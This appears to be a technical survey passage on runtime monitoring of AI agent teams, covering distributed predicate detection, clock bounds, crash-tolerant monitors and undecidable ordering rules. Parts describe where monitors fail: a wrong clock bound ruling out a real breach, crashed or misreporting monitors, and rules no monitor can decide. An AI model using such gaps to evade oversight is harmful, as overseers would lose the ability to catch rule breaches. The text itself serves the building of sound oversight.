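The spending limit is much easier to check. Each event changes the total by a fixed amount (+60, −40 or +50), so the monitor needs to find the consistent cut whose events have the largest sum. This is a standard maximum-flow problem, which computers can solve without going through every state. Here the largest sum is $110, from the cut that leaves out the −40. Mittal and colleagues list relational conditions, which include such sums, among those with efficient algorithms. However, the maximum-flow method shows only whether a breach was possible.

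Mittal and colleagues also use the easy parts of a condition to narrow the search for states that satisfy the hard parts. They first compute a *slice*, a reduced version of the run that keeps every state satisfying the easy part and as few others as possible. In their example with three processes, this reduces 30 consistent cuts to six, and the monitor checks the rest of the condition only on those six. For conditions that count events, such as "exactly two agents have approved", Chauhan and Garg's *Fast Detection of Stable and Count Predicates in Parallel Computations* gives an algorithm that visits only the states that satisfy the condition.

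### Conditions that each agent can check for itself

A condition is *conjunctive* if it consists of parts joined by "and" that each depend on only one agent. "A is editing the file and B is editing the file" is conjunctive. "The total is above $100" generally isn't, because whether A's $60 is too much depends on B's amount. In the three-event example, however, the total exceeds the limit exactly when A is at $60 and B is at $50, so the condition is conjunctive there.

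*Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* (Stoller, 2000) explains Garg and Waldecker's efficient algorithm for such conditions. Each agent reports only the periods during which its own part of the condition was true, marked with vector clocks. The monitor keeps a queue of these periods for each agent and compares the periods at the front. If one ended before another began, the monitor discards the earlier one. When every queue has a period at the front and none of them ended before another began, the condition possibly held.

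Suppose A has $60 committed during two separate periods. After the first, A cancels the commitment and sends B a message, and B commits $50 only after receiving it. The monitor discards A's first period because it ended before B's began. If no message establishes an order between A's second period and B's, the monitor reports a possible breach.

The monitor can safely discard A's first period because B's later periods begin even later, so they can't overlap with it either. The monitor never has to return to a discarded period, and its work grows with the number of events per agent multiplied by the square of the number of agents. For ten agents with 100 events each, that is 10,000, compared with 10²⁰ combined states.

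Garg and Waldecker also give an efficient algorithm for "definitely". A set of periods certainly overlapped if the start of each one happened before the end of every other. In the version with messages, A's $60 happened before B's $50, which happened before A's cancellation. B never cancelled, so its period could not have ended before A's began.

### Clocks with a known error bound

Agents run on machines whose clocks can be kept close together by a protocol such as NTP. Let ε be the clock error bound, the most by which two of the clocks may differ. If the timestamps of two events are more than ε apart, their order is certain. Marzullo and Neiger therefore extend happened-before, so that event $e$ also counts as earlier than event $f$ whenever

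$$C(e) + \varepsilon < C(f),$$

where $C$ is the timestamp from the agent's own clock. The lattice then loses every cut that contains $f$ but not $e$.

Suppose ε is 0.25 seconds and the agents exchange no messages. A commits at 10.0 seconds and cancels at 12.0, by its own clock. Without clocks, there are six consistent cuts.

| B's timestamp for its $50 | What is certain | Consistent cuts left | Breach |
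|---|---|---|---|
| 11.0 s | B committed between A's two events | 4 | Definite |
| 11.9 s | B committed after A did, but may have done so before or after A cancelled | 5 | Possible |
| 12.4 s | B committed after A cancelled | 4 | Ruled out |

These verdicts concern the real-time order.

If message delays also have a limit, the monitor can draw conclusions from hearing nothing. Suppose updates take at most one second to arrive. If the monitor has heard nothing new from B, then B's commitment had not changed as of about a second ago, so the monitor doesn't need to wait for B to finish thinking. Marzullo and Neiger show that the monitor will detect a definite breach within the maximum message delay plus 2ε after the last event involved. Here that is 1.5 seconds, plus the time the monitor needs to compute its answer.

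Stoller's method gives each event an interval that contains its real time, with a lower end $\mathrm{lwr}$ and an upper end $\mathrm{upr}$. For events of different agents, $e$ *definitely occurred before* $f$ if

$$\mathrm{upr}(e) < \mathrm{lwr}(f),$$

and $e$ *possibly occurred before* $f$ unless $f$ definitely occurred before $e$.

Stoller then defines "possibly held" and "definitely held" as Cooper and Marzullo do, but with this order in place of happened-before. A third verdict, *Inst*, means the timestamps prove that one particular combined state existed. If B commits at 11.0 seconds, Inst holds because A's $60 and B's $50 certainly overlapped. In the mixed-versions example, if the two switches came too close together to order, the condition definitely held but Inst does not hold. Detecting Inst also takes little computation, because the amount needed grows only slightly faster than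 the total number of events.

The intervals can be wider for some events, for example when a machine's clock has not synchronised for a while. They can also cover the uncertainty within a tool call. If B sent its order at 11.0 seconds and got the confirmation at 11.8, the commitment took effect somewhere in between, so the interval should include both times. For a deployment that takes 30 seconds, the interval is at least 30 seconds wide, so accurate clocks make little difference.

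Stoller leaves out happened-before, partly because recording it requires adding information to every message, which is difficult without the source code. Agents can also coordinate by clock time, without exchanging messages. Suppose A's permit to edit a file expires at 10:05, and B, knowing this, takes the permit at 10:06. A monitor with only vector clocks would report that both possibly held the permit at once, which timestamps would rule out. But messages can establish the order of events that are too close together for clocks to separate, so Stoller recommends using both timestamps and happened-before where possible.

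Clocks also greatly reduce the number of combined states. Suppose every agent acts once every 2 seconds and ε is 0.25 seconds. Each state of A can then overlap with at most three states of B. If each agent has 100 events, three agents have at most about 900 combined states, and ten have at most about two million. In Stoller's analysis, the number grows linearly with the length of the run when the clock error is small compared with the time between events. In Stoller's simulations, it also grew slowly with the number of processes under those conditions, but exponentially when events were close together.

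AI agents often act slowly enough to benefit from this. Stoller reports that clocks can usually stay within a few milliseconds of each other on a local network, and within a few tens of milliseconds across the internet. If two agents, A and B, each act every 2 seconds and their clocks differ by at most 10 milliseconds, only about 1% of A's actions are too close in time to one of B's to order. But among 950 such agents, each action has about nine others within 10 milliseconds, so a monitor for a team that large would still need to track only relevant events.

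### Rules about sequences, checked with a solver

So far the forbidden condition has been a single combined state. Many rules instead concern a sequence, such as "no order before someone has approved the supplier". In *Distributed Runtime Verification Under Partial Synchrony*, Ganguly, Momtaz and Bonakdarpour check such rules with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical constraints has a solution.

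The rule is first turned into a small state machine that ends in "satisfied" or "violated" once the verdict is final. The solver then receives the events, everything known about their order from messages and clocks, and the requirement that each consistent cut contain one more event than the last. If it finds a sequence of cuts that leads to "violated", a violation is possible. The monitor repeats the search for "satisfied" and reports every possible verdict. If "violated" is the only one, the violation is definite.

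The solver can't handle long logs, so Ganguly and colleagues cut them into segments. Each segment starts ε early so that the solver can still reorder events near the boundary, and the monitor carries forward every machine state that the previous segment could have reached. Different processors can work on the segments in parallel.

Most of their tests used randomly generated logs with 10 events per second from each process and an ε of 250 milliseconds. At that rate, about five events from each other process fall within ε of any given event. For agents that act every 2 seconds, the average would be a quarter of an event, so the test logs were much harder to order than those of most agents. The running time rose steeply with ε and with the number of processes. Extra messages didn't change the running time, which Ganguly and colleagues explain by saying that the clock bound already establishes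 most of the order. Adding processors reduced the running time, up to about 40 processors.

*Runtime Verification of Partially-Synchronous Distributed System* (Ganguly, Momtaz and Bonakdarpour, 2023) added a method that rewrites the rule after each segment to express what still has to happen. This cut the running time by about 35% on the generated logs. In a test modelled on the request limits of Google Sheets, the new method kept up with three events per second from each user, compared with two for the old method, while Google allowed one per second. Most of these tests involved about a dozen processes or fewer, so they don't show that the method could keep up with hundreds of agents.

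Ganguly and colleagues also recorded the real order of events for the generated logs, but did not give it to the monitor. The monitor always reported the true verdict, but it sometimes also reported a second, false one. These false warnings became more common as ε increased, because the monitor had to consider more possible orders.

*Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) describes a solver-based monitor and argues that any monitor must choose among accuracy, concurrency and efficiency. In *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony*, Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues (2024) give up some accuracy for speed. Their monitor assumes that each change could have happened at any time within ε of its timestamp. It then combines the agents' possible behaviours without checking that a single set of clock errors could explain them all.

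The approximation can turn a conclusive verdict into "unknown". In the earlier example, A cancels at 12.0 seconds and B commits at 12.4, with an ε of 0.25. Taken separately, A's cancellation could have happened as late as 12.2 and B's commitment as early as 12.2, so the approximate monitor can't rule out a breach. An exact monitor can, because events with timestamps 0.4 seconds apart must have happened in timestamp order.

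The approximate monitor covers every real possibility along with some impossible ones, so its conclusive verdicts are still correct. In many experiments it was faster than the exact solver, by up to a factor of a million. Bonakdarpour and colleagues also combined the two, which kept the exact method's accuracy and saved time on average. They tested their monitors on generated data, a swarm of drones that had to stay apart, and a water distribution system.

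### When the clock bound is wrong

All these conclusions depend on ε. Suppose B's clock runs 0.6 seconds ahead of A's, but the monitor assumes a maximum difference of 0.25. B's commitment is timestamped 12.4 but took place at 11.8 by A's clock, before A cancelled at 12.0. The total did reach $110, yet the monitor rules out a breach. This is worse than an "unknown", because nobody will investigate it.

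*Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Yingchareonthawornchai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when the clock bound a monitor assumes differs from the real one. A monitor that assumes too small a bound misses violations, and one that assumes too large a bound raises false alarms. The most cautious monitor assumes no bound and relies only on happened-before. It misses no violations, but many of its alarms are for combinations of states that the real bound would have ruled out.

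For conjunctive conditions whose parts become true at random moments, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues calculated the share of such a monitor's alarms that would survive the real bound. If each part is true only for an instant, the share is

$$\left(1 - (1-\beta)^{\varepsilon}\right)^{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, ε is the real bound in milliseconds, and β is the chance that an agent's part is true in any given millisecond. Suppose each part is true about once a second (β = 0.001). With two agents and a bound of 250 milliseconds, about 22% of the alarms survive. With 50 agents, practically none do. The bound would have to be about 6 seconds for almost 90% to survive, and at 3 seconds only about 8% would. Between those values, a modest error in estimating the bound greatly changes how far people can trust an alarm.

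A monitor that assumes a finite bound can miss violations as well as raise false alarms. Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues found that when the real bound is small, a monitor tuned to keep both kinds of error very low becomes highly sensitive to errors in the bound it assumes. They suggest accepting more false alarms when the condition is rare and missing it would be serious, and accepting some misses when the condition occurs often. A generous bound therefore suits a rare but expensive overspend.

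Message timestamps can show that the assumed bound on clock difference is wrong. If A's clock shows 12.0 when it sends a message and B's shows 11.2 when it receives it, the clocks must differ by at least 0.8 seconds, because B can't have received the message before A sent it. A monitor that assumed a bound of 0.25 seconds should then withdraw any verdict that depended on it. But if the receiver's clock is ahead, the message just appears to have taken longer, which doesn't contradict the bound. In the example with B's clock 0.6 seconds ahead, only a message from B to A could expose the error, and only if it arrived in less than 0.35 seconds.

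## Several monitors that may crash

The methods described so far send all records to one monitor. Records from distant machines reach it late, and if it crashes, nothing checks the agents. An operator can instead run several monitors, each close to the agents it watches. But these monitors can also crash, and a monitor waiting for another can't tell whether the other is slow or has crashed.

*On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, by Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers, studies what monitors that may crash can establish together if none of them waits for another.

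### Answering without waiting

An algorithm is *wait-free* if each process finishes without waiting for any other. In Fraigniaud and colleagues' model, any number of monitors may crash. Each monitor holds one part of the system's state, such as the records of one agent, and all of them can use a shared memory, which works like a notice board. A monitor takes three steps:

1. It writes its part on the board.
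2. It reads the whole board at once.
3. It reports an *opinion*, chosen from a fixed list.

It may write and read several times before it reports, but the number of times is fixed in advance.

Every monitor writes before it reads, so the last one to read finds what every participating monitor wrote. It can't tell that it was last, because for all it knows another monitor is about to write. Earlier readers have smaller views, and of any two views, one always contains the other.

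An operator, who may be a person or a program, collects the opinions and works out whether the state is *legal*, meaning it complies with the rule. The operator counts how many monitors gave each opinion but ignores which ones gave it. The only requirement is that no collection of opinions can come from both a legal state and an illegal one.

If two of five monitors crash before writing, only the other three parts of the state can be checked. The rule therefore has to define which partial states are legal, as well as which complete ones.

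### Why "stop if any monitor answers no" can fail

A common design stops the system as soon as any monitor reports a violation. Fraigniaud and colleagues test this design on a rule about requests and acknowledgements, which here are requests for approval and the approvals people grant. The state is legal if every request has an approval and every approval has a request.

Suppose monitor 1 holds a request to deploy and monitor 2 holds the grant. Monitor 1 reads the board before monitor 2 writes to it, and finds a request without a grant. If monitor 2 had crashed, this would be the whole state, and monitor 1 would have to answer "no". Monitor 1 can't distinguish the two cases, so it answers "no" here too, and the operator stops a team that followed the rule.

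Interpreting the answers differently, for example by stopping only if all monitors answer "no", doesn't help. Two states show why:

- **Granted (legal):** monitor 1 holds the request, and monitor 2 holds both the request and its grant.
- **Open (illegal):** monitor 1 holds the request, and monitor 2 holds nothing.

In both states, monitor 1's part on its own is illegal and monitor 2's is legal. Monitor 1 must therefore answer "no" when it sees only its own part, and monitor 2 must answer "yes" when it sees only its own. Let *x* and *y* be the answers that monitors 1 and 2 give when they see everything.

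| Order | Monitor 1's view | Monitor 2's view | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 finishes first | Its own part | Everything | no, *y* |
| Both write, then both read | Everything | Everything | *x*, *y* |
| Monitor 2 finishes first | Everything | Its own part | *x*, yes |

If *y* is "yes", the top row contains one answer of each kind. If *x* is "no", the bottom row does. Otherwise *x* is "yes" and *y* is "no", so the middle row does. So whatever program the monitors run, some order of steps produces one "yes" and one "no". This can happen in both the legal state and the illegal one, so an operator who receives one answer of each kind can't tell which state the system is in.

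If the monitors exchange information more often, this only adds rows between the top and the bottom. Only one monitor's view changes from each row to the next, so the answers still have to be mixed somewhere along the way. *Algorithms and Lower Bounds for the Number of Opinions in Wait-free RV* (Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and colleagues, 2016) uses the same argument for a rule about agreement. Bonakdarpour and colleagues note in their overview of open problems that even one request and one acknowledgement need three opinions.

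According to Fraigniaud and colleagues, stopping at any "no" works for exactly those rules for which every part of a legal state is also legal. "At most one agent has the deployment permit" is such a rule, but "exactly one agent has the permit" is not, because a monitor that doesn't see the permit's holder would have to answer "no".

### Red, orange and green

Leader election needs three opinions. Suppose each agent in a team follows a coordinator and has its own monitor. The state is legal if all the agents follow the same coordinator and the coordinator is one of them. Each monitor writes down which agent it watches and whom that agent follows, reads the board, and reports a colour.

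| What the monitor's view contains | Opinion |
|---|---|
| Agents that follow different coordinators | Red |
| Agents that all follow one coordinator, whose own part is missing | Orange |
| Agents that all follow one coordinator, whose own part is there | Green |

The operator concludes that the state is legal if there is at least one green and no red.

Suppose A follows B, B follows itself, and C follows itself. The monitors finish in the order A, B, C, unless some crash before they start.

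| Monitors that take part | Opinions | Operator's conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | Orange | Illegal | The coordinator is missing |
| A's and B's | Orange, green | Legal | Both agents follow B |
| All three | Orange, green, red | Illegal | C follows a different coordinator |

The conclusion is correct in every case because the last monitor to read has the full view. If the agents follow different coordinators, that monitor reports red. If they all follow one coordinator that is present, it reports green, and no other monitor can have found a disagreement. If the coordinator is missing, no monitor can report green.

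Red is final, because no further part can remove a disagreement. Orange and green are both provisional, so two opinions are too few. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that no other program or way of interpreting the opinions would make two enough for this rule.

### How often a judgement can flip

In the example, the state went from illegal to legal and back to illegal as more monitors took part. The *alternation number* of a rule measures how long this can go on. It is the largest $k$ for which there are partial states

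$$s_1 \subset s_2 \subset \dots \subset s_k$$

such that each contains everything in the one before it, and legal and illegal states alternate. For the coordinator rule it is 3. It can't exceed the number of monitors, since each step adds at least one monitor's part.

The *opinion number* of a rule is the smallest number of opinions with which monitors can check it. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that it stays close to the alternation number in the worst case:

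- With $n$ monitors, for every $k$ below $n$, some rule with alternation number $k$ needs at least $k$ opinions. For $k = n$, some rule needs $n + 1$.
- For every rule with alternation number $k$, $k + 1$ opinions are enough.

So with 16 monitors, some rule needs 17 opinions, but no rule needs more.

Monitors can manage with $k + 1$ opinions if each one reports a number. The monitor starts from "legal" and counts the most flips between legal and illegal that could occur as parts are added to reach its own view. The number is even if the view is legal and odd if it is illegal. Adding parts never lowers the count, so the highest number reported always matches the full view, and the operator only needs to check whether that number is even. For the coordinator rule, the numbers run from 0 to 3, so this general method uses one more opinion than the colours do.

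The proof that some rules need so many opinions extends the argument for two monitors. With two monitors, the possible runs formed a line with "no" at one end and "yes" at the other, and some run in between had to produce both answers. With three monitors, the runs fill a large triangle divided into many small ones. Each small triangle represents one run, and its corners represent the three monitors' views. The runs in which one monitor never starts lie along the sides of the large triangle. Fraigniaud and colleagues choose rules for which legality flips again when the third monitor joins. They apply a version of Sperner's lemma, a theorem about colouring the corners in such a divided triangle, to show that some small triangle must have corners of three different colours, which means that the monitors in that run give three different opinions. Each further flip can force another opinion in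 the same way.

Fairly natural rules can need many opinions. For example, a rule may allow a team up to $c$ coordinators and require that some agent has nominated each of them. Fraigniaud and colleagues show that monitoring this rule with $n$ monitors takes exactly $\min(2c, n) + 1$ opinions. For two coordinators and 16 monitors, it takes five. Each monitor reports green or orange with the number of coordinators it sees, or red if it sees more than two. An orange outweighs a green only if the orange has the higher number.

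Extra information can reduce the number of opinions needed. *Minimizing the Number of Opinions for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Decision Using Well-Quasi Orderings* shows that three are enough for every rule if each monitor also receives a short certificate, whose length barely grows with the number of monitors. Two are not always enough, however long the certificates are. But someone has to produce the certificates, and a party with the whole state that could do so could often check the rule itself.

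### Two request rules joined together

The rules so far concern a single state. *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification* (Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues) extends the method to rules about a history. It starts from an existing set of four verdicts. "Satisfied" and "violated" are final, as they were for a single monitor with an unfinished log. The other two, *presumably satisfied* and *presumably violated*, replace "unknown" and depend on whether the history would comply if it ended now.

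An example rule is "a grant never comes before its request, and a request eventually gets a grant". When a fact is missing from a monitor's view, the monitor uses a default value, which is false in this example. Four verdicts are enough for one request. The two final verdicts take precedence over "presumably violated", which takes precedence over "presumably satisfied".

Four verdicts fail when the same rule has to hold for two requests, such as deploying a change and deleting old data. In both columns of this table, someone has already granted the deployment.

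| | No deletion request | Deletion request still open |
|---|---|---|
| View of the monitor that finishes first | Deployment request, but not its grant | Deployment request and its grant |
| Its verdict | Presumably violated | Presumably satisfied |
| View of the monitor that finishes last | Everything | Everything |
| Its verdict, which is correct | Presumably satisfied | Presumably violated |

The operator receives one verdict of each kind in both cases, but the correct answers are opposite. The monitor with more information is right each time, but the operator can't tell from the verdicts which monitor had more.

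Bonakdarpour and colleagues therefore add a degree of certainty to the provisional verdicts. Each monitor counts how many times the judgement could have flipped as facts were added, from none up to those in its view. The degree is half that count, rounded up.

| Facts in the view | Flips | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Presumably satisfied, degree 0 |
| Deployment request | 1 | Presumably violated, degree 1 |
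| Deployment request and grant | 2 | Presumably satisfied, degree 1 |
| The same, plus the deletion request | 3 | Presumably violated, degree 2 |
| Both requests and both grants | 4 | Satisfied |

A final verdict still outranks all others. Otherwise the verdict with the highest degree takes precedence, and at equal degrees "presumably satisfied" outranks "presumably violated". If there is no deletion request, the operator receives "presumably violated, degree 1" and "presumably satisfied, degree 1", and correctly concludes that the rule is presumably satisfied. If the deletion request is open, the operator receives "presumably satisfied, degree 1" and "presumably violated, degree 2", and correctly concludes that the rule is presumably violated.

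For these rules about histories, the alternation number counts the flips themselves, not the states between them. A rule with alternation number $k$ then needs at most

$$2\lceil k/2 \rceil + 4$$

verdicts. The two joined requests have an alternation number of 4, which gives eight verdicts: the two final ones, and two provisional ones at each of the degrees 0, 1 and 2. Each further request adds two flips, so ten joined requests would take 24 verdicts. Bonakdarpour and colleagues also prove that this can't be improved much. For every even $k$, some rule with alternation number $k$ needs more than $k$ verdicts if there are more than $k$ monitors, however many times the monitors exchange information.

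The verdict on a plain prohibition such as "never delete the live database" can flip only once, because nothing a monitor learns later can undo a deletion. Four verdicts are enough for this rule. "No deletion without prior approval" is also a safety property, but a deletion looks like a violation until a monitor learns of the approval, so the verdict can flip back. Joining several such rules into one therefore raises the alternation number, and it is simpler to have the monitors report on each rule separately.

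### What the model leaves out

Bonakdarpour and colleagues assume that the system's state doesn't change while the monitors write, read and report. A single agent that acts every 2 seconds might leave enough time for this, but 950 of them produce an event about every 2 milliseconds. The monitors could instead judge a recorded state that stays fixed while they work, such as a Chandy–Lamport snapshot or the state at a LangGraph barrier, but their verdict would apply to that state, not the present one. Extending the method to systems that keep changing is still an open problem, because the monitors would have to reconcile views of different states.

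The guarantee applies when monitors crash before they start on a state, but not when one crashes partway through. A monitor might write its part to the board so late that no other monitor reads it, and then crash without reporting, so that no opinion would reflect that part.

A monitor crash can also lose information. If only C's monitor receives C's records and it crashes before writing, the others can report "legal" although C follows a different coordinator. Their answer is correct for the parts they hold but wrong for the whole team. Giving every agent two monitors on separate machines would prevent a single crash from causing this error.

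Every monitor must also report its observations truthfully. A single false red makes the operator stop the team, and a false verdict with a high degree of certainty overrides any number of correct verdicts with lower degrees. Bonakdarpour and colleagues leave Byzantine monitors, which may misreport what they have observed, as an open problem. If the monitors are language models, misreporting matters more than the number of opinions.

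Sharing everything also adds overhead, which the model ignores. Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, in *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors*, describe monitors that weigh the overhead of exchanging a fact against its use in checking their rules. In their smart-home example, one monitor can detect that the gas valve is open and another that the residents are asleep, so neither alone can check that the valve is never open while the residents sleep. A prototype reached conclusive verdicts more often than existing methods did. Each of its monitors also distinguishes facts that are false from facts it cannot observe.

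### Agreeing on one log

Monitors that can agree on one log don't need degrees of certainty. As Bonakdarpour and colleagues explain, these monitors can pool their observations into a single state and each check the rule on it. They all reach the same verdict, so "satisfied", "violated" and "unknown" are enough, as they are for one monitor.

No algorithm can guarantee such agreement in the wait-free model. In practice, monitors can use a protocol such as Paxos or Raft, which adds an entry to the log only when a majority of the monitors has accepted it. Any two majorities share at least one monitor, so two conflicting entries can't both take the same place in the log. The protocol makes progress if a majority stays alive and message delays are eventually bounded. Until delays are bounded, monitors may keep treating slow monitors as crashed.

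Five monitors can tolerate two crashes. If an outage cuts off three, the other two can't add to the log. Verdicts on the existing entries still hold, but new events go unchecked until a third monitor returns. Meanwhile, a gate that depends on the log has to either block every action or let actions through without a check.

Wait-free monitors don't avoid this problem entirely, because something has to run the board. Fraigniaud and colleagues note that the monitors can simulate it by exchanging messages, but only if a majority of them work correctly. The advantage of wait-free monitors is that they need no bound on delays.

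| | Separate opinions | One agreed log |
|---|---|---|
| What has to work | The board (if simulated by messages, a majority of monitors) | A majority of monitors, with delays that are eventually bounded |
| When delays have no bound | Monitors that can use the board still answer | New verdicts may never come |
| When a majority is cut off | Monitors answer only if the board runs elsewhere | No new verdicts |
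| Verdicts | May differ, so the operator has to interpret them | The same from every monitor |

For most agent platforms, the agreed log seems the better choice because existing software provides it and its verdicts are easier to understand. But it may be too slow for a gate. Bonakdarpour and colleagues point out that even monitors with synchronised steps need a minimum number of rounds to agree, and the system may change before they finish.

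Agreement also doesn't make the log complete. If A's revocation has reached none of the monitors, they will all agree on a log without it and report that B's deployment was fine. The log's order for concurrent events comes from the protocol, so checking a rule about real-time order still requires other evidence.

### What to do with a mixed set of opinions

An operator shouldn't settle disagreements between wait-free monitors by majority vote, because a vote gives the monitors with the least information as much weight as the one with the most. In a team of five, four monitors may report green before the fifth writes that its agent follows a different coordinator. The fifth then correctly reports red, but it would lose the vote four to one.

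Acting on the first few opinions is also risky. An orange on its own means the state is illegal, but an orange and a green together mean it is legal. The operator should therefore wait for every monitor that has written on the board. If one of them hasn't reported after a set time, the result is "unknown", and the operator can start a new check. The operator can act on a red at once, however, because red is final.

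While the result is provisional or unknown, a gate can treat doubtful actions the same way it treats a gap in the log. "Presumably violated" may only mean that a person hasn't answered a request yet. That justifies holding the action that needs the approval, but not shutting down the team.

Real monitors can also send more than a verdict. Even 24 verdicts fit into five bits, and a monitor could attach a vector clock showing which records its verdict takes into account. The operator could then use the verdict that covers every record the others cover. Without a shared board there may be no such verdict, because each of two monitors may have records that the other lacks. In that case someone with access to the records has to merge them and check the rule again. If the records are confidential, a monitor with the necessary permission can do this and send the operator only the result.

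## Which of two agents acted first

Fraigniaud and colleagues' monitors check a state that doesn't change during the check, but agents usually keep acting while they are being monitored. In *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025) study monitors for a system that never pauses, and prove that such monitors can't check any rule that depends on which of two agents acted first. They also show how to recover part of this ability by changing the way agents make their calls.

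In their model, several monitoring processes call a shared service, such as a database or a deployment server. For AI agents, each process can be a monitor that passes on the calls of one agent. It repeats six steps:

1. It takes the next call from its agent.
2. It exchanges information with the other monitors through a shared memory.
3. It sends the call to the service.
4. It receives the reply.
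5. It exchanges information again.
6. It reports a verdict.

The service is a black box that may give any reply after any delay. A monitor sees its own calls, the replies to them, and whatever the other monitors post in the shared memory. It must be wait-free, and it may stall for any length of time between steps.

The *history* of a run is the sequence of all calls and replies in real-time order. A rule classifies each history as correct or incorrect, and the monitors must determine whether the run's history is correct.

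### Swapping a write and a read

Suppose the service stores one number, initially 0, for the release that a website should run. Agent A writes 7. Agent B reads the number and gets 7.

| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's monitor exchanges information | The same |
| 2 | B's monitor exchanges information | The same |
| 3 | A writes 7 and gets a confirmation | B reads and gets 7 |
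| 4 | B reads and gets 7 | A writes 7 and gets a confirmation |
| 5 | A's monitor exchanges information and reports | The same |
| 6 | B's monitor exchanges information and reports | The same |

The first history is correct, but the second is wrong because B got 7 before anyone had written it. In both runs, though, A's monitor sent the same write and got the same confirmation, and B's monitor sent the same read and got 7. Neither monitor posted or read anything between steps 3 and 4, so each ends in the same state in both runs and reports the same verdicts.

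The monitors are wrong about the first run if they raise an alarm and wrong about the second if they don't. Adding a verdict such as "probably correct" doesn't help, because they would give it in both runs. For a state that doesn't change, the alternation number of a rule limits how many verdicts the monitors need, but here no number of verdicts is enough. Castañeda and Rodríguez show that more powerful operations on the shared memory don't help either.

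The same swap also hides a more ordinary fault than a store returning a value too early. Suppose B reads 0. That result is correct if B read before A wrote, but wrong if A had already received confirmation of its write when B read.

Although no monitor crashes in either run, the possibility of a crash rules out the obvious remedy, a lock that a monitor takes in its second step and releases in its fifth. With a lock, the monitors would know the order, because B's monitor could not send its read until A's had finished. But if a monitor crashed while holding the lock, the others would wait forever.

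Tools for ordinary software have this problem too. Castañeda and Rodríguez cite El-Hokayem and Falcone, who found that different monitors gave inconsistent verdicts on the same Java program, and they attribute the inconsistency to the tools neglecting the real-time order of operations.

### Deciding a rule, strongly or weakly

A rule is *strongly decidable* if monitors exist that never raise an alarm on a correct history and always eventually raise at least one alarm on an incorrect history. One alarm is enough because the monitor that raises it can set a flag in the shared memory, and the others can then repeat the alarm forever.

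A rule is *weakly decidable* if every monitor raises only finitely many alarms on a correct history and infinitely many on an incorrect one. This guarantee is much less useful to an operator, because an alarm may occur on a correct history and a quiet period may be followed by more alarms.

The theorem uses a third term. A rule is *real-time oblivious* if it is indifferent to how the events of different agents interleave. More exactly, take any correct history and split it into a finite beginning α and the rest, β. Let α′ be any reordering of α that keeps each agent's own calls and replies in sequence. If $L$ is the set of correct histories, the rule is real-time oblivious when

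$$\alpha\beta \in L \implies \alpha'\beta \in L$$

for every such split and every such reordering. Castañeda and Rodríguez prove that monitors in their model can decide a rule only if it is real-time oblivious. This covers strong and weak decidability and any other scheme in which the verdicts alone determine whether the history was correct, even one with infinitely many verdicts.

The proof gets from one order to the other by small changes. Suppose an event of B comes before an event of A in a correct history, and we want to swap them. The monitors may have exchanged information between the two events, so swapping them directly could change the information the monitors have. The proof first moves the steps that A's monitor took between the events to a point before B's event. This may change what A's monitor reads, and the verdicts may change too, but the calls and replies stay in the same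 order. The history is therefore still the same correct one, so the verdicts must still mean "correct".

Now A's monitor does nothing between the two events, and A's event can move ahead of B's without leaving any monitor in a different state. The monitors give the new history the same verdicts, so it must also be correct. Repeating this swap finitely many times produces any reordering of the beginning of the history.

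Monitors in this model can sometimes determine the order. If A's monitor posts a note after its reply, and B's monitor reads the note before sending its call, A went first. But the same history could have occurred with the note arriving too late, and a guarantee has to hold in that run too.

### A counter that is allowed to lag

Indifference to order is necessary but not sufficient. Castañeda and Rodríguez show this with a shared counter that may lag behind, which could be counting the tests that a team of agents has finished. It has to meet three conditions:

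- An agent never reads a number smaller than the number of its own earlier additions.
- An agent never reads a smaller number than it read the last time.
- Once all additions have stopped, every agent eventually reads the correct total.

The first two conditions concern one agent at a time, and reordering doesn't change the total, so the rule is real-time oblivious. It still isn't strongly decidable. Suppose A adds one and from then on reads 1, while B reads 0 again and again. If B reads 0 forever, the counter is faulty, so some monitor must eventually raise an alarm. But right after the alarm B may start to read 1, and the counter was only slow. The alarm was then false, and no monitor can take it back. (In the paper's own example A also reads 0 after its addition, which already breaks the first condition, so the argument needs this small repair.)

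The rule is weakly decidable. Each monitor announces its agent's additions in the shared memory before the agent makes them. After each call, the monitor compares the latest number its agent has read with the announced total and raises an alarm if they differ. Breaking either of the first two conditions triggers a permanent alarm. Once the additions stop, the announced total stops changing, so a correct counter matches it from some point on, while a faulty one keeps producing alarms. The proof assumes that the additions eventually stop.

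Castañeda and Rodríguez conjecture that the only strongly decidable rules are trivial ones, meaning those a service could satisfy with no communication between the processes.

### Approvals and actions with no message between them

For a team of agents, the theorem distinguishes between rules that sound alike. In this table, each agent's calls go through its own monitor, as in the model.

| Rule | Indifferent to the order between agents? | What the monitors can decide |
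|---|---|---|
| No agent deletes the live database | Yes | The rule, strongly |
| An agent runs its own tests before it deploys | Yes | The rule, strongly |
| Every deletion eventually gets an approval, before or after it | Yes | The rule, weakly, if the deletions stop at some point |
| No agent deletes anything before another agent has approved it | No | Nothing |
| B does not deploy after A has revoked its approval | No | Nothing |

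The second and fourth rules both require one event to come before another. A single monitor sees both events in the second rule, but in the fourth the approval and the deletion pass through different monitors, and swapping their order changes neither monitor's view. The last rule is "no deployment after a revocation", with "after" meaning later in real time. Six truthful records of A and B left the verdict on this rule "unknown", and the theorem shows that exchanging more notes before and after each call can't guarantee a verdict.

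"Nothing" means that no guarantee covers every run. If A approved on Monday and B deleted on Thursday, a note will almost certainly have passed between the monitors in the meantime, and an operator could reasonably act on it. An operator can't count on such a note when the two calls are close together or the monitors are slow.

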